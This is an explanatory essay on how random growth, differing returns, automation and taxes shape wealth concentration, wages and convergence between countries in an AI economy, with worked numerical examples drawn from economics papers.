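Two fortunes can grow apart even if neither owner has an advantage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anna and Ben start with equal wealth and expect the same return, but luck moves each fortune up or down by about 20% in a typical year. After 25 years, there is an even chance that one is more than 2.6 times as rich as the other, and after a century, more than 6.7 times. Good luck in one year doesn't make bad luck more likely in the next, so the gap between them doesn't tend to close.

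Economists call this random growth. *The Dynamics of Inequality* (Gabaix, Lasry and colleagues, 2016) notes that random growth alone would make inequality rise without limit, so every theory that uses it adds some stabilising force. For wealth, that force could be a tax, a failed venture, an heir who spends too much, or the division of an inheritance after a death.

### The race between growth and resets

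In the simplest model, a fortune outgrows the economy by μ a year on average. Each year it also has a chance d of being reset to the typical starting wealth, which grows in step with the economy. The shares of wealth held by the rich stabilize if μ is below d, but wealth concentrates without limit if μ is above d.

Suppose d is 4%, so that a fortune lasts 25 years on average. If μ is 2%, existing fortunes as a group grow 2% a year faster than the economy but lose 4% a year to resets, so they shrink relative to the economy, and new fortunes make up the difference. If μ is 6%, the group gains 2% a year overall and doubles relative to starting wealth about every 35 years, even though most fortunes in it don't last that long.

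The resulting distribution has a Pareto tail, which means that each time a wealth threshold doubles, the number of people above it falls by a constant factor. The Pareto exponent sets this factor. At an exponent of 2, doubling the threshold leaves a quarter as many people above it. At 1.4, it leaves about 38% as many, so a lower exponent means more very large fortunes. At 1, it leaves half as many, so each doubling adds a group with the same total wealth as the last, and the sum over all groups has no limit. Below 1, each richer group owns more in total than the one beneath it.

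In the model of Gabaix and colleagues, rewritten for average growth and with s for the yearly volatility of a fortune, the exponent is

exponent = (√(m² + 2 × s² × d) − m) ÷ s², where m = μ − s² ÷ 2

Here m is the growth of a typical fortune. It is lower than average growth because a few lucky fortunes pull the average up. The table uses a volatility of 20% and d = 4%, and the last column assumes that the Pareto law holds for the whole population.

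| μ | Pareto exponent | Share of wealth owned by the richest 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 10% |
| 2% | 1.4 | 26% |
| 3% | 1.2 | 49% |
| 3.5% | 1.1 | 69% |
| 4% | 1.0 | Never settles, approaches 100% |
| 6% | 0.7 | Never settles, approaches 100% |

In the last two rows, the proportion of people above any fixed multiple of starting wealth still settles, but a few enormous fortunes keep raising average wealth. So there is no stable division of wealth.

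Lecture notes from Queen's University (2015) derive the rule without volatility, which gives an exponent of d ÷ μ. At μ = 2%, the exponent is 2 instead of 1.4, so volatility makes the distribution more unequal, but the boundary stays at μ = d. *The Distribution of Wealth and Fiscal Policy* (Benhabib, Bisin and Zhu, 2011) cites a study of the 400 richest Americans between 1988 and 2003 that found an average exponent of 1.49. That is close to the second row, but many other combinations of growth, volatility and resets would fit it too.

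The boundary also depends on resets coming at random. Equitable Growth's *The Pareto distribution and r > g* quotes the economist Charles Jones, who attributes Pareto distributions to "exponential growth that occurs over an exponentially-distributed amount of time". The largest fortunes are mostly those that have gone unusually long without a reset. If every fortune ended after exactly 25 years, the average fortune would reach only 4.5 times its starting size, even with μ = 6%. People have limited lifespans, but family trusts and foundations can continue indefinitely.

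### Lucky families

In Benhabib and colleagues' model of inheritance, each household earns one rate of return for life and leaves its wealth to a single child. A family's wealth in the next generation is its present wealth times a random factor, plus an amount that depends on wages. Wages don't affect the exponent, because they add to a fortune while returns multiply it. The richest families have had high returns for several generations in a row.

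Suppose a family's fortune has a one in four chance of doubling each generation and otherwise halves, and the family adds some savings from wages each time. Most fortunes shrink, but a few double several times in a row. The exponent is about 1.6, so among large fortunes, each doubling of wealth leaves about a third as many families. If the chance of doubling rises to one in three, the exponent falls to 1, and families' shares of total wealth no longer settle. Two thirds of fortunes still halve every generation, so the typical rich family can be in decline while wealth as a whole becomes more concentrated.

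Luck of this sort is common in practice. According to the studies that Benhabib and colleagues cite, the yearly return on an individual house has a standard deviation of about 14–15%. Private businesses are riskier still, and three quarters of their total value belongs to households that have at least half their wealth in such businesses.

Random growth, however, does not easily explain fast changes. Gabaix and colleagues show that, in a model without a lower limit on income, the distribution as a whole approaches its new shape at a rate of about d after a change in the economy, and its upper tail adjusts more slowly. With d = 4%, the half-life for the whole distribution is 17 years. The ratio of total wealth to starting wealth adjusts at a rate of only d − μ, so its half-life is 35 years at μ = 2% and about 140 years at μ = 3.5%. When μ is close to d, a distribution can become more unequal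 for centuries before it settles.

The share of income going to the top 1% of Americans rose by at least five percentage points between the 1970s and the time of the study, much faster than the standard model allows. Gabaix and colleagues therefore add two features to the model. Some people may have persistently higher growth than others (type dependence), or growth may be faster for those who already have more (scale dependence). Scale dependence that persists corresponds to a θ above zero in the equation for Anna and Ben. It also means there is no single μ. Fortunes of $10 million might outgrow the economy by 2% a year and fortunes of $10 billion by 6%. Wealth would then concentrate without limit among a few owners, while the distribution further down would look stable.

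### Do the rich earn higher returns?

Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues (2020), in *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth*, measured returns for every taxpayer in Norway. Norway has a wealth tax, so its records show people's income and what they own, including private businesses. Between 2005 and 2015, the average return on net worth after inflation was 3.8%. The annual return for someone at the 90th percentile of wealth was about 18 percentage points higher than for someone at the 10th.

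Much of that difference comes from people near the bottom, who have large debts relative to what they own and lose money on average, so it is weak evidence on whether a billionaire's fortune grows faster than a millionaire's. But returns also rose steadily with wealth among people who owned more than they owed, and rose faster at the very top. Taxes reduced the 18-point difference to 10 points, because Norway taxed wealth and income from capital progressively.

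The rich may earn higher returns because they take more risk, because they are better at investing, or because a large sum gives them access to better investments. Fagereng and colleagues tried to separate these explanations. Measured characteristics, including wealth and the riskiness of what people owned, accounted for about a third of the variation in returns. Allowing each person a constant advantage or disadvantage raised the share explained to half. These personal differences had a standard deviation of about five percentage points a year. They appeared even in insured bank deposits, where nobody is paid for taking risk, so some people are better at finding or switching to a good account.

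Bach, Calvet and Sodini concluded that the rich earn higher returns mostly as compensation for taking more risk. This is partly consistent with an earlier version of the paper by Fagereng and colleagues. They found that lasting personal differences explained most of the link between wealth and returns below the 95th percentile, but that risk also mattered at the top, where μ has the greatest effect on concentration.

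A five-point annual advantage would be more than enough to cross the boundary at d = 4% if it lasted forever. But the data cover 11 years of returns, and children of parents with very high returns tend to fall back towards the average. If the advantage had a half-life of eight years, as in Wossnig's simulation, it would make a fortune at most about 1.8 times as large as it would otherwise have been. The Norwegian data are therefore stronger evidence that θ is positive than that it is permanent.

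### How automation changes returns

Even if everyone earns the same return, a higher return widens the wealth gap between people who already own something and people who are starting out. *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2019) models this effect. In the model, people start life with no wealth, accumulate it at a constant rate, have a constant chance of dying each year, and leave nothing to their children. Automation raises the demand for capital, and because people supply more capital only if it pays more, returns are permanently higher.

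In the model, the rate at which people accumulate wealth (μ) divided by the death rate (d) equals the net capital share, which is capital's share of income after depreciation. The Pareto exponent for total income is the inverse of this ratio, or 1 divided by the net capital share. The last column gives the top 1%'s share of income among people with the same wage.

| Net capital share | Pareto exponent | Income share of the top 1% |
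|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.3 | 4% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 10% |
| 70% | 1.4 | 25% |
| 90% | 1.1 | 63% |

The exponent approaches 1 as the capital share approaches 100%, so Albrecht's dispute with Trammell and Patel over the capital share is also about how unequal the top of the distribution becomes. If the net capital share stopped at 70%, inequality would be high but stable. If a rise in the gross share went entirely to replacing equipment, as in the earlier example with 20% depreciation, the top of the distribution would not change in the model.

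The model leaves out inheritance and differences in returns, both of which could push μ above d. It also describes only a long-run state. Moll and colleagues treat their numerical results as a first exploration rather than a test. In those results, the automation of routine jobs since 1980 explains about 60% of the change in relative wages. Automation also lowers real wages in the bottom and middle of the distribution, partly because some of the gains go to owners of capital as higher returns.

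### Cheap advice and new founders

AI could remove some of the differences found in Norway and increase others. A cheap assistant that moved savings to the best deposit account would help people who now keep their money in a bad one. But if better advice still costs more than worse advice, large investors have an advantage. Spending $100,000 a year on AI research would cost a $1 billion fund 0.01% of its assets and a $1 million fund 10%.

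Small investors can share such costs through a pooled fund if the fund can buy the same assets. Trammell and Patel suggest letting banks invest savings deposits more freely, even if the government must then back stronger deposit insurance. They would also make it easier for fast-growing companies to sell shares to the public, or tax companies more if they stay private. Without such measures, they expect unequal access to reinforce itself. If ordinary people own very little, companies have little reason to pay for a public listing to reach them.

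Even equal advice wouldn't produce equal fortunes. The forum post *If all invested dollars are managed by agents, will competition consolidate* describes a scenario in which everyone hands their money to the same powerful AI at the same time. The agents pursue different ideas at first, some get lucky, and the winners buy whatever is still worth owning. The post predicts that a single conglomerate may end up with everything, which assumes that large organisations run by AI never become inefficient. The point about luck holds without that assumption, because random growth separates fortunes even when everyone has the same skill.

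New companies have so far been one of the main ways for people without an inheritance to overtake those with one. Among Norwegians who were in the poorest tenth by net worth in 2004, 21% of private business owners reached the richest tenth within 11 years, compared with 7% of everyone else. Although some of these owners were poor only on paper, with valuable businesses and larger debts, their rise shows how much people's wealth rankings can change.

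Founders slow the growth of older fortunes by taking part of the economy's growth. If new founders gain companies worth 2% of all wealth each year, older fortunes as a group must grow two percentage points more slowly than total wealth. Trammell and Patel predict that AI entrepreneurs will end this turnover. That is less certain if anyone can rent an equally good system, because a person with little money could then start a company that used to need a large staff. But thousands of others could rent the same system and get the same idea, leaving little profit for any of them. Founders would keep displacing old fortunes only if they contributed something that can't be rented, such as unusual knowledge or customers' trust.

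### Taxes as a brake

A tax can keep wealth shares stable by reducing μ or raising d. In the formula for the exponent, lecture notes from Queen's University (2020) subtract the wealth tax rate from the growth rate of existing fortunes. With μ = 6% and d = 4%, a wealth tax of more than 2% a year would bring μ back below the boundary of 4%. A 3% tax would reduce μ to 3%, at which the richest 1% own about half of all wealth, and a 4% tax would reduce their share to about a quarter. This assumes that the tax leaves pre-tax returns unchanged and that owners don't avoid it. If returns rise with wealth, the tax rate has to rise with wealth too, or the largest fortunes may keep outgrowing smaller ones.

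Inheritance taxes apply less often than yearly taxes. A 40% tax on a fortune that changes hands every 30 years has the same long-run effect as shrinking it by 1.7% a year. To offset a μ of 6%, the tax would have to take about 83%. If a fortune outgrew the economy by 20% a year, it would become about 400 times as large relative to the economy between deaths, and even a 99% tax wouldn't offset that. Longer lives would weaken the tax further. So in a fast-growing economy, a yearly tax can restrain fortunes much better than an inheritance tax.

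Trammell and Patel nevertheless want to tax large inheritances and subsidise small ones, because this should discourage saving less than other taxes on wealth would. People tend to care more about their own future spending than their heirs', and Trammell and Patel cite research which found that about half of what people leave is money they had set aside in case they lived longer. Benhabib and colleagues also find that taxes on estates and capital income can greatly reduce inequality, since these taxes take the most from families on a lucky streak. However, in an earlier version of that work, *The distribution of wealth and fiscal policy* (2009), Benhabib and Bisin calculated that total welfare was highest with no estate tax and with more inequality than the minimum achievable.

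Governments could also require the rich to spend. Trammell and Patel consider extending the minimum spending rule for foundations to individuals. The two families who earned 20% and saved 90% and 70% of their income spent 2% and 6% of their wealth a year, so a minimum of 6% would make both fortunes grow at 14%. But if one family earned a higher return, its fortune would still grow faster. Trammell and Patel describe the rule as a clumsy 100% tax on saving above some level.

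Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, recommend that governments rely mainly on taxing consumption if labour earns little but people still do most of the consuming, because taxes on wages would then raise almost nothing. A consumption tax at a constant rate is equivalent to a tax on wages plus a one-time tax on existing wealth. It doesn't discourage saving, because it takes the same share of spending now and later.

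For the same reason, a consumption tax doesn't slow the growth of large fortunes. Trammell and Patel agree that a flat consumption tax paid back equally to everyone would be efficient in a fully automated economy, but they say ownership would still become completely concentrated. The tax would still narrow differences in living standards. If it took a third of all spending and paid the money back equally, nobody would have to live on less than a third of average consumption. Whether this is enough depends on why one objects to inequality. Trammell and Patel want to spread ownership itself, because owning the machines brings political power and because the rich could delay their spending until a friendlier government cut the tax.

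Korinek and Lockwood think governments would have to tax capital directly if autonomous AI systems came to use most resources for purposes other than human consumption. They compare this tax to a harvest, because taking more now leaves less to grow. In a simple version of their model, the best yearly tax on such capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, which they put at about 4%. That rate is meant to raise income for humans, not to keep fortunes equal, so it might not bring μ below d.

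### Who pays a tax on capital?

Albrecht argues that workers would bear a capital tax as long as they earn wages. If savers insist on a certain return after tax, they respond by saving less. Capital shrinks until its return before tax has risen enough to compensate them. With fewer machines, workers produce and earn less. Owners couldn't avoid a worldwide tax by moving their capital, but they could still spend it. He adds that the damage is worse when workers and machines are easy to substitute for each other, because firms then give up more machines when capital becomes more expensive.

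A tax on owners in the example economy with an elasticity of substitution of 2 and 20% depreciation shows what his argument depends on. The government now takes half of owners' income after depreciation and gives it all to workers.

| | Capital | Wages | Tax revenue | Workers' total | Owners' income after tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 9 | 1.08 | 0 | 1.08 | 0.36 |
| Tax, savers insist on 4% | 4 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
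| Tax, savers accept 2.8% | 6.25 | 0.96 | 0.18 | 1.14 | 0.18 |

In the second row Albrecht is right, and workers lose even though they get all the revenue. In the third row, savers accept a lower return and workers come out ahead. His claim depends on how much people cut their saving when returns fall. He calls a fixed required return a reasonable benchmark for the long run, but Moll and colleagues think it more natural to assume that it rises with the amount of capital. The table also shows only the outcome after investment has adjusted. At first, more of the tax falls on owners because they can't immediately undo past investments.

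A progressive tax could avoid much of the problem. If small savers were exempt and willing to save at a 4% return, they could buy the machines that the largest owners no longer wanted. Capital and wages would then stay about the same, while the largest fortunes grew more slowly. This works only if small savers have enough money and can invest it almost as well as large investors. Trammell and Patel admit that if large investors earn more from the same assets, spreading ownership loses some of that advantage.

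Governments can also tax income that doesn't depend on anyone's saving. Korinek and Lockwood distinguish the normal return, which investors need before they will invest, from rents, which are anything above that. Taxing the profit from a monopoly or a unique dataset doesn't reduce investment if the tax leaves the normal return untaxed. In practice, rents are hard to distinguish from the reward for a risky investment that succeeded. Albrecht himself mentions the economist Basil Halperin's reply that governments could tax consumption or land instead.

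After full automation, there would be hardly any wages left to reduce, but the tax would slow growth. Trammell and Patel accept slower growth in order to limit inequality. Today, they argue, a lower saving rate makes an economy poorer without permanently changing its growth rate, because growth comes from better technology. If growth came from building more machines, saving less would permanently lower the growth rate. Suppose a tax reduced growth from 15% to 13% a year and doubled the share of income that went to poorer people. Compared with having no tax, they would be better off for the first 35 years and worse off after that, although still far richer than at the start.

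### Taxing what can move

Owners can also move their capital abroad, and fast growth makes this easier. They rarely have to ship a factory, because they can build the next one somewhere else. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries who reacts to a tax in one by putting all new investment into the other. The low-tax country has twice as much capital as the other after around a decade with a 5% return, but in less than a year with a 100% return. Automated factories could also go where there are few workers, or even to international waters or space, outside any country's control.

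One country's wealth tax might therefore leave μ almost unchanged for the owners it was meant to restrain. Large countries can pressure tax havens, as the United States did in 2010 when it threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from America unless they reported their American customers. Trammell and Patel worry that a haven that attracted most of the world's robots could become too powerful to threaten. They hope that AI might make international agreements easier to monitor and enforce, but call this hope tenuous.

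Token taxes avoid part of this problem. In *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose a percentage charge on the tokens an AI provider sells, collected in the country where the customer uses the model. At a 10% rate, a provider that sells $1 of tokens owes that country's government 10 cents, wherever the provider's data centre is. Companies that run the models in the cloud would check the reported numbers. Irwin and colleagues say that taxing models people run on their own hardware is an open problem, and the spread of open-weight models makes it a large one.

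Korinek and Lockwood support a token tax while humans remain the main consumers, as long as it applies only to final use. Taxing the AI that businesses use to make other things would discourage investment, as a tax on robots or compute would. Limited to final use, a token tax is a consumption tax on one kind of product. It could raise money even from AI whose owners live abroad, but an owner who reinvested everything would pay very little of it, so it would do little to slow the growth of the largest fortunes.

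## What happens to people who own no capital

Slower growth at the top doesn't by itself help someone who has nothing to invest. Clara, a third hypothetical person, owns no capital, so she earns nothing from it however high the return. But she has a job that pays $35,000 a year, and she needs $30,000 to live on. If she invests the other $5,000 every year at a return of 10%, she has about $286,000 after twenty years, and the income from it almost covers her living costs. People can start earning a wage without owning anything, so wages are how most people without an inheritance acquire capital.

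If AI pushes her wage below her living costs, she can't begin. People who already have some savings may lose them.

### How much wealth replaces a wage

Suppose someone with wealth W earns a return r on it and a wage y, and has to spend c a year. Then

yearly change in wealth = r × W + y − c

If the wage is higher than living costs, wealth grows even from zero. If it is lower, wealth grows only when the income from capital covers the shortfall, which requires

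W > (c − y) ÷ r

The right-hand side is the critical wealth. It is very sensitive to the wage and the return.

| Living costs | Wage | Transfer | Return | Critical wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | $20,000 | None | 10% | $100,000 |
| $30,000 | None | None | 10% | $300,000 |
| $30,000 | None | None | 5% | $600,000 |
| $15,000 | None | None | 10% | $150,000 |
| $30,000 | None | $20,000 | 10% | $100,000 |

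Small differences in starting wealth near the threshold become large. In the first row, someone who starts with $110,000 has $200,000 after 23 years, while someone who starts with $90,000 has nothing left. This is a poverty trap, in which people below some level of wealth stay poor or get poorer while those above it get richer.

The last two rows show two ways to lower the threshold. Cheaper goods reduce c, and a transfer has the same effect as a wage of the same size. A transfer of $30,000 would remove the threshold, and a larger one would let Clara start saving again.

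Automation could also raise the return, r. If wages disappeared but r rose from 10% to 30%, the critical wealth would be $100,000, the same as with a $20,000 wage and a 10% return. People with moderate savings might therefore do well under full automation while people with none were ruined.

Living costs also make larger fortunes grow faster, even when everyone earns the same return. With no wage, a 10% return and living costs of $30,000 a year, a fortune of $400,000 grows by 2.5% a year and one of $4 million by 9.25%, so θ is positive in this range. The effect would be very small for Anna and Ben, because $30,000 is a tiny part of what either of them earns.

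### A fixed cost of entry

A different trap appears when the best investment can only be made in one large amount. In *Income distribution and macroeconomics*, Galor and Zeira (1993) studied education, which is of little use in small portions and which people often can't borrow enough to pay for. Families who can't afford it stay unskilled and leave their children too little to afford it either. The initial distribution of wealth therefore affects a country's output and investment in the long run. They concluded in an earlier version of the paper (1988) that an economy with a relatively equal distribution of wealth is likely to end up richer.

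Productive AI capital could have a similar entry cost, such as the minimum stake in a private company that owns robots. Suppose entry costs $200,000 and raises a person's lifetime income from $200,000 to $900,000. In this example, savings double over a lifetime, but debts grow sixfold because lenders charge borrowers much more than they pay savers. Each person leaves a quarter of their final wealth to one child. The table shows two families that both start by borrowing.

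| Generation | Inheritance, first family | Inheritance, second family |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $160,000 | $140,000 |
| 2 | $165,000 | $135,000 |
| 3 | $173,000 | $128,000 |
| 4 | $184,000 | $116,000 |
| 5 | $201,000 | $108,000 |
| Long run | $250,000 | $100,000 |

The dividing line is $150,000. Interest consumes the second family's gains until, in the fourth generation, borrowing is no longer worthwhile and the family gives up on access. The first family eventually stops needing loans. The ratio between them settles at 2.5:1, so this kind of trap produces a bounded gap.

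The trap disappears if people can buy a small share of the same investment, or borrow at the rate savers earn. Anyone can already pay a few cents to use an AI model, but buying a small share of the most profitable companies is harder. Borrowing might also become harder without wages, because lenders could no longer count on a salary for repayment. They could take the AI hardware as security instead, but a chip that lost 30% of its value every year would be poor security for a long loan.

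Poor families used to have another way to cross the threshold, even if they owned nothing. As long as machines need workers, investment by the rich raises wages, and higher wages can lift these families over it. Models of wages disagree mainly about whether this still works after automation.

### Machines that compete with the young

*Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* (Sachs and Kotlikoff, 2012) models an economy in which everyone lives for two periods. Young people have no wealth or skills and do unskilled work. They invest part of their wages in machines and in their own training, and live on the income from both when they are old. Machines replace unskilled workers but need skilled workers to design and run them.

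Better machines always raise skilled pay in this model. They lower unskilled pay if

ease of replacing unskilled workers with machines × skilled workers' share of income > ease of replacing skilled workers with the output of machines and unskilled workers

where "ease" means the elasticity of substitution. In the paper's example, machines are a perfect substitute for unskilled workers and suddenly become ten times as productive. The unskilled wage immediately falls from 5.10 to 2.53. Older people, who own the machines and the skills, receive a windfall. But the young now save half as much as before, so the next generation works in an economy with fewer machines and fewer skills, which lowers its wages again.

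The first two wages below are the published ones, and the other numbers come from solving the same model. (The paper states that the exponent on machine and unskilled work is 0.5, but its wages require 0.6.)

| | Before | When machines improve | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled wage | 5.10 | 2.53 | 2.03 |
| Total output | 18.1 | 51.9 | 22.7 |
| Consumption when young | 2.6 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Consumption when old | 13.0 | 49.3 | 20.6 |

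"Misery" is a strong word for the last column, because later generations consume more over their lives than people did before the machines improved. But they are much poorer when young. In the model, the net effect is as bad as consuming about 21% less at every age, because youth and old age have equal weight and an extra dollar matters more to someone who has few. If the government taxes part of the first older generation's windfall and shares it with everyone born later, all generations can gain.

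In later work, the outcome depends on more conditions. Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015), in *Robots*, find that better robots are more likely to hurt the young when people save little and when goods that robots can make easily replace goods they can't. In some versions, small improvements leave people worse off in the long run while large ones leave them better off, so early losses would not reliably predict the final result. Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, in *Robots Are Us*, describe how machines can reduce demand for what they make by impoverishing the people who buy it. They favour redistribution tailored to specific generations and skills, and warn that a blunt policy such as mandatory open-source technology can make matters worse. Diffusion may narrow the gap between Anna and Ben without helping Clara.

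### A race between automation and investment

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides all work into small tasks that differ in complexity, and machines take over the simplest first. The tasks are gross complements, so a shortage of one holds back the rest. Automation has two opposite effects on wages. It crowds workers into fewer tasks, which lowers their pay. But it also makes additional machines worth buying, and as machines are added, the remaining human tasks become the bottleneck again, which raises workers' pay.

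Workers earn more than the machines that could replace them as long as

capital ÷ labour > automated share of tasks ÷ remaining share of tasks

with capital and labour measured by how much of a task they can do. If machines can do 90% of tasks, there must be more than nine units of capital for each unit of labour. At 99%, there must be more than 99.

Suppose machines take over a constant percentage of the remaining tasks each year, so that some are always left. With the paper's parameters, its formulas give these long-run results:

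| Remaining tasks automated each year | Output growth | Wage growth | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2% | Stays above zero |
| 5% | 10% | 10% | Stays above zero |
| 12% | 18% | 12% | Approaches zero |
| 15% | 18% | 6% | Approaches zero |
| More than 18% | 18% | None | Approaches zero |

In the third and fourth rows, workers get richer every year while their share of income falls toward zero. According to the paper, the share approaches one in this range, but that can't be right if wages grow more slowly than output. The last row is the only one in which investment fails to keep up with automation, and there wages fall to a floor and stay there.

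These thresholds are favorable to workers because owners in the model eventually save 56% of all income. If they saved 30%, capital could grow by only 5% a year in the long run, and wages would fall to the floor whenever automation was faster than that.

When there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be, machines eventually do all of them and wages collapse however much people save. In a simulation where full automation takes 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before it is complete. If it takes five years, they collapse after about three. The parameters imply a starting wage of about 1.4 and a floor of 0.5, a loss of nearly two thirds. In another simulation, AI automates many tasks quickly but leaves a long tail of difficult ones. Wages again collapse, but they start to rise around the ninth year, when investment catches up.

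Scarce natural resources make the outlook worse. If minerals or land receive 10% of income and their supply is fixed, wages peak after about ten years even in the slow 1% scenario, and labour is no longer scarce after 25. Wages then decline towards the hurdle rate, which is 0.14 with these parameters. But AI that speeds up technological progress would raise the return to every input, including labour. Korinek and Suh also find that workers gain if society reserves enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges, or slows automation down, though slowing it reduces output by a growing share.

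### Could workers do without AI?

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Wages in his model approach the cost of the compute that could replace workers, but he proves that total wages can't fall below their pre-AGI level if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If they fell below it, a group of workers could move to a zone without AGI, produce what they used to, and be better off.

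The two results are compatible because they start from different economies. Restrepo's workers have no computers at first and produce everything themselves. Korinek and Suh's floor of 0.5 is likewise what people would produce without capital, but their workers start at 1.4 because they already have machines. The collapse takes away the benefit of those machines. Farmers who moved to a zone without AGI would still need land and tractors, and would have to outbid the owners of AI for them. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if other resources are scarce, though he expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy.

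Workers lose in absolute terms when their productivity depends on something scarce that they don't own and that machines can also use. This also explains the losses in Sachs and Kotlikoff's model, where unskilled workers need skilled workers, who can now earn more by working with machines.

A guarantee about total wages doesn't protect any particular person's pay. If compute is scarce, Restrepo expects firms to automate gradually and total wages to rise as they do. If compute is plentiful and firms adopt each new algorithm immediately, pay drops suddenly for people whose last remaining task AI learns to do. Others may earn large premiums because firms can't automate their work yet.

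His figures suggest that labour's share might take a long time to disappear even after someone invents AGI. He puts the capacity of all computers at about 10²¹ operations per second and that of a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so today's computers would together match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. To match eight billion, capacity would have to grow 80,000-fold to 8 million-fold, which would take 16 to 23 years if it doubled every year. This estimate is very rough, because an efficient program may need far fewer operations than a brain to do the same job.

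### Falling behind and becoming poorer

If Clara's wage stays at $35,000 while average income rises tenfold, she falls far behind, but she can still save $5,000 a year. Whether she is caught in the poverty trap depends on her wage relative to her living costs.

But relative losses can become absolute when people compete for things that machines can't make. Suppose Clara spends $20,000 a year on manufactured goods and $10,000 on rent. Automation cuts the cost of the goods to $5,000, but richer people bid up land until her rent triples to $30,000. She now needs $35,000 a year, which is her whole wage, so she can no longer save. If she lost her job, she would need $350,000 invested at a 10% return to avoid running down her wealth.

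The evidence so far points more to a relative loss of labour income than to a general collapse. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) judge AI's economic effects disappointing outside narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing. They attribute this to slow adoption and to the investment and reorganisation that firms need before they benefit from a new technology. They also cite a 2025 study by Minniti and colleagues that found that AI development lowers labour's share of income across European regions. Total wages can rise even when labour's share falls. If wages fell from 60% to 55% of income while income grew by 20%, total wages would rise by 10%.

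Older data give limited support to the idea that technology hurts the young first. According to Sachs and Kotlikoff, American men aged 45–54 had a median income 4% higher than men aged 25–34 in 1950, 11% higher in 1970 and 41% higher in 2011. Among women, the older group's advantage fell slightly after 1970, from 15% to 11%. These figures predate modern AI, and competition from foreign workers could explain part of the change among men.

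### Income without wages

Most governments rely heavily on wage taxes to pay for support, and Korinek and Lockwood warn that these taxes would raise little once wages fell to a small share of national income. A 30% tax on wages raises 18% of national income when wages are 60% of it, but only 3% when they are 10%. Funding for transfers would therefore shrink as more people came to need them.

Growiec and colleagues divide income among physical capital (including chips and robots), human work and AI software to find out what governments could tax or share. Most of the income goes to the scarcest essential input.

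| Role of AI | Physical capital's share | Human share | AI software's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool for people | Settles below 100% | The rest | Approaches zero |
| Does some essential tasks alone | Settles below 100% | The rest | Approaches zero |
| Can do all essential tasks | Approaches 100% | Approaches zero | Approaches zero |

Software's share of income may rise sharply at first, but it eventually disappears, even in the last row, where AI does all the cognitive work, because software is easier to multiply than the machines it runs on. This result assumes that software and machines are gross complements and that each input earns roughly what it contributes. A company with a monopoly on the best AI could keep charging more.

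Like Trammell and Patel, they expect income to become as unequally distributed as capital, but they assume that inequality in capital ownership stays constant. The threshold for Clara suggests that ownership would also become more concentrated, since people below it have to sell assets to pay for food and rent. Inequality among humans could also fall if autonomous AI systems took over most of the capital and left everyone with only a small part of the economy.

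The paper calls an equal cash payment neutral for inequality, before considering who pays for it. This is true of the dollar gap between incomes but not of their ratio. If one person has $10,000 a year and another has $90,000, giving each an extra $20,000 reduces the ratio from 9:1 to 3.7:1. Growiec and colleagues report that experiments with such payments generally found improved well-being and little reduction in work, but no country has adopted them permanently.

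They think the most durable remedies are payments financed by taxes on capital, or universal basic capital, which gives everyone a right to part of the income from capital. A token tax would eventually raise very little because it falls on software. If Clara has no wage and capital returns 10% a year, $300,000 in shares gives her the same income at first as a cash payment of $30,000 a year. The shares keep up with the economy if they entitle her to a fixed fraction of all capital, whereas politicians would have to keep raising the cash payment. But if the return fell to 5%, the shares would pay her only $15,000 a year.

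Growiec and colleagues add that people shouldn't be able to sell these holdings. If Clara sold $20,000 of her shares to pay for an emergency, the remaining $280,000 would earn $2,000 a year less than she needs. She would have to sell more shares each year to make up the difference, and after about 27 years she would have none left.

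## Whether poorer countries can still catch up

A country whose people own little capital has mostly labour to sell, and it has to buy its first machines with what that labour earns. Japan and South Korea started out this way and became rich. If AI makes labour cheap everywhere, other countries may not be able to do the same.

### How poor countries have grown faster than rich ones

Poor countries should earn higher returns on capital because machines are scarce, and they can adopt methods that richer countries have already paid to invent. A clothing factory in a poor country benefits from both advantages because it combines imported machines and designs with cheap local workers. Its owners reinvest the profits, and wages rise as more factories compete for workers.

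Foreign investment seems to have mattered less than domestic investment, which most fast-growing countries relied on, according to lecture slides from Gabriel Zucman's *Global Inequality and Growth*. The slides also include the finding that foreign investment helps a country's output catch up but not its income. A foreign-owned factory adds to the host country's output, but its profits go abroad.

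Western countries pulled away from the rest of the world from the nineteenth century until the middle of the twentieth. In *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence*, the economists Dev Patel, Justin Sandefur and Arvind Subramanian found that poorer countries had been slowly catching up since the mid-1990s, mainly because their own growth had sped up. According to CORE Econ's *Uneven development on a global scale*, a person at the 90th percentile of world income had 72 times the income of a person at the 10th percentile in 1950 and 32 times in 2022, even though inequality rose within many countries. But Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian have since published *We Were Wrong About Convergence* (2026), so their earlier finding is no longer a safe guide to the present.

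### When cheap labour loses its value

Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, warn that AI could stop or reverse this convergence. In their simplest model, a poor country has only labour. It exports goods made with that labour, and rich countries combine them with capital to make everything people consume. World output is K^α × L^(1−α), where K is capital and L is labour, and workers receive a share of 1 − α. Automation raises α, which reduces the workers' share.

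The poor country's income depends on its terms of trade, the price of its exports relative to its imports. More automation raises world output, which increases what people will pay for labour, but it also reduces labour's share. The table shows both effects for an invented case in which α rises from 0.4 to 0.5.

| | Before | Right after automation | Once investment has adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
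| Capital per worker | 2 | 2 | 3.6 |
| World output per worker | 1.32 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Poor country's income per worker | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.95 |

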